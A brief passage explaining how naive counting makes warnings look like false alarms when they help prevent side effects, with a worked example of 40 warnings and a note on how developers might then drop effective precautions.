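The simplest method of counting also makes warnings look less accurate the more side effects they help prevent. Of the 40 warnings, 20 were well founded. If developers had prevented none of those 20 side effects, the apparent false alarm rate would have been 50 per cent. They prevented 10, which raised it to 75 per cent. Preventing all 20 would have raised it to 100 per cent.

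Developers who trust the apparent false-alarm rate may then drop precautions that work. The side effects would return, the apparent rate would fall, and developers would have a reason to take the precautions again. The rate would then alternate between high and low, much as the refitted hospital model's risk scores did.
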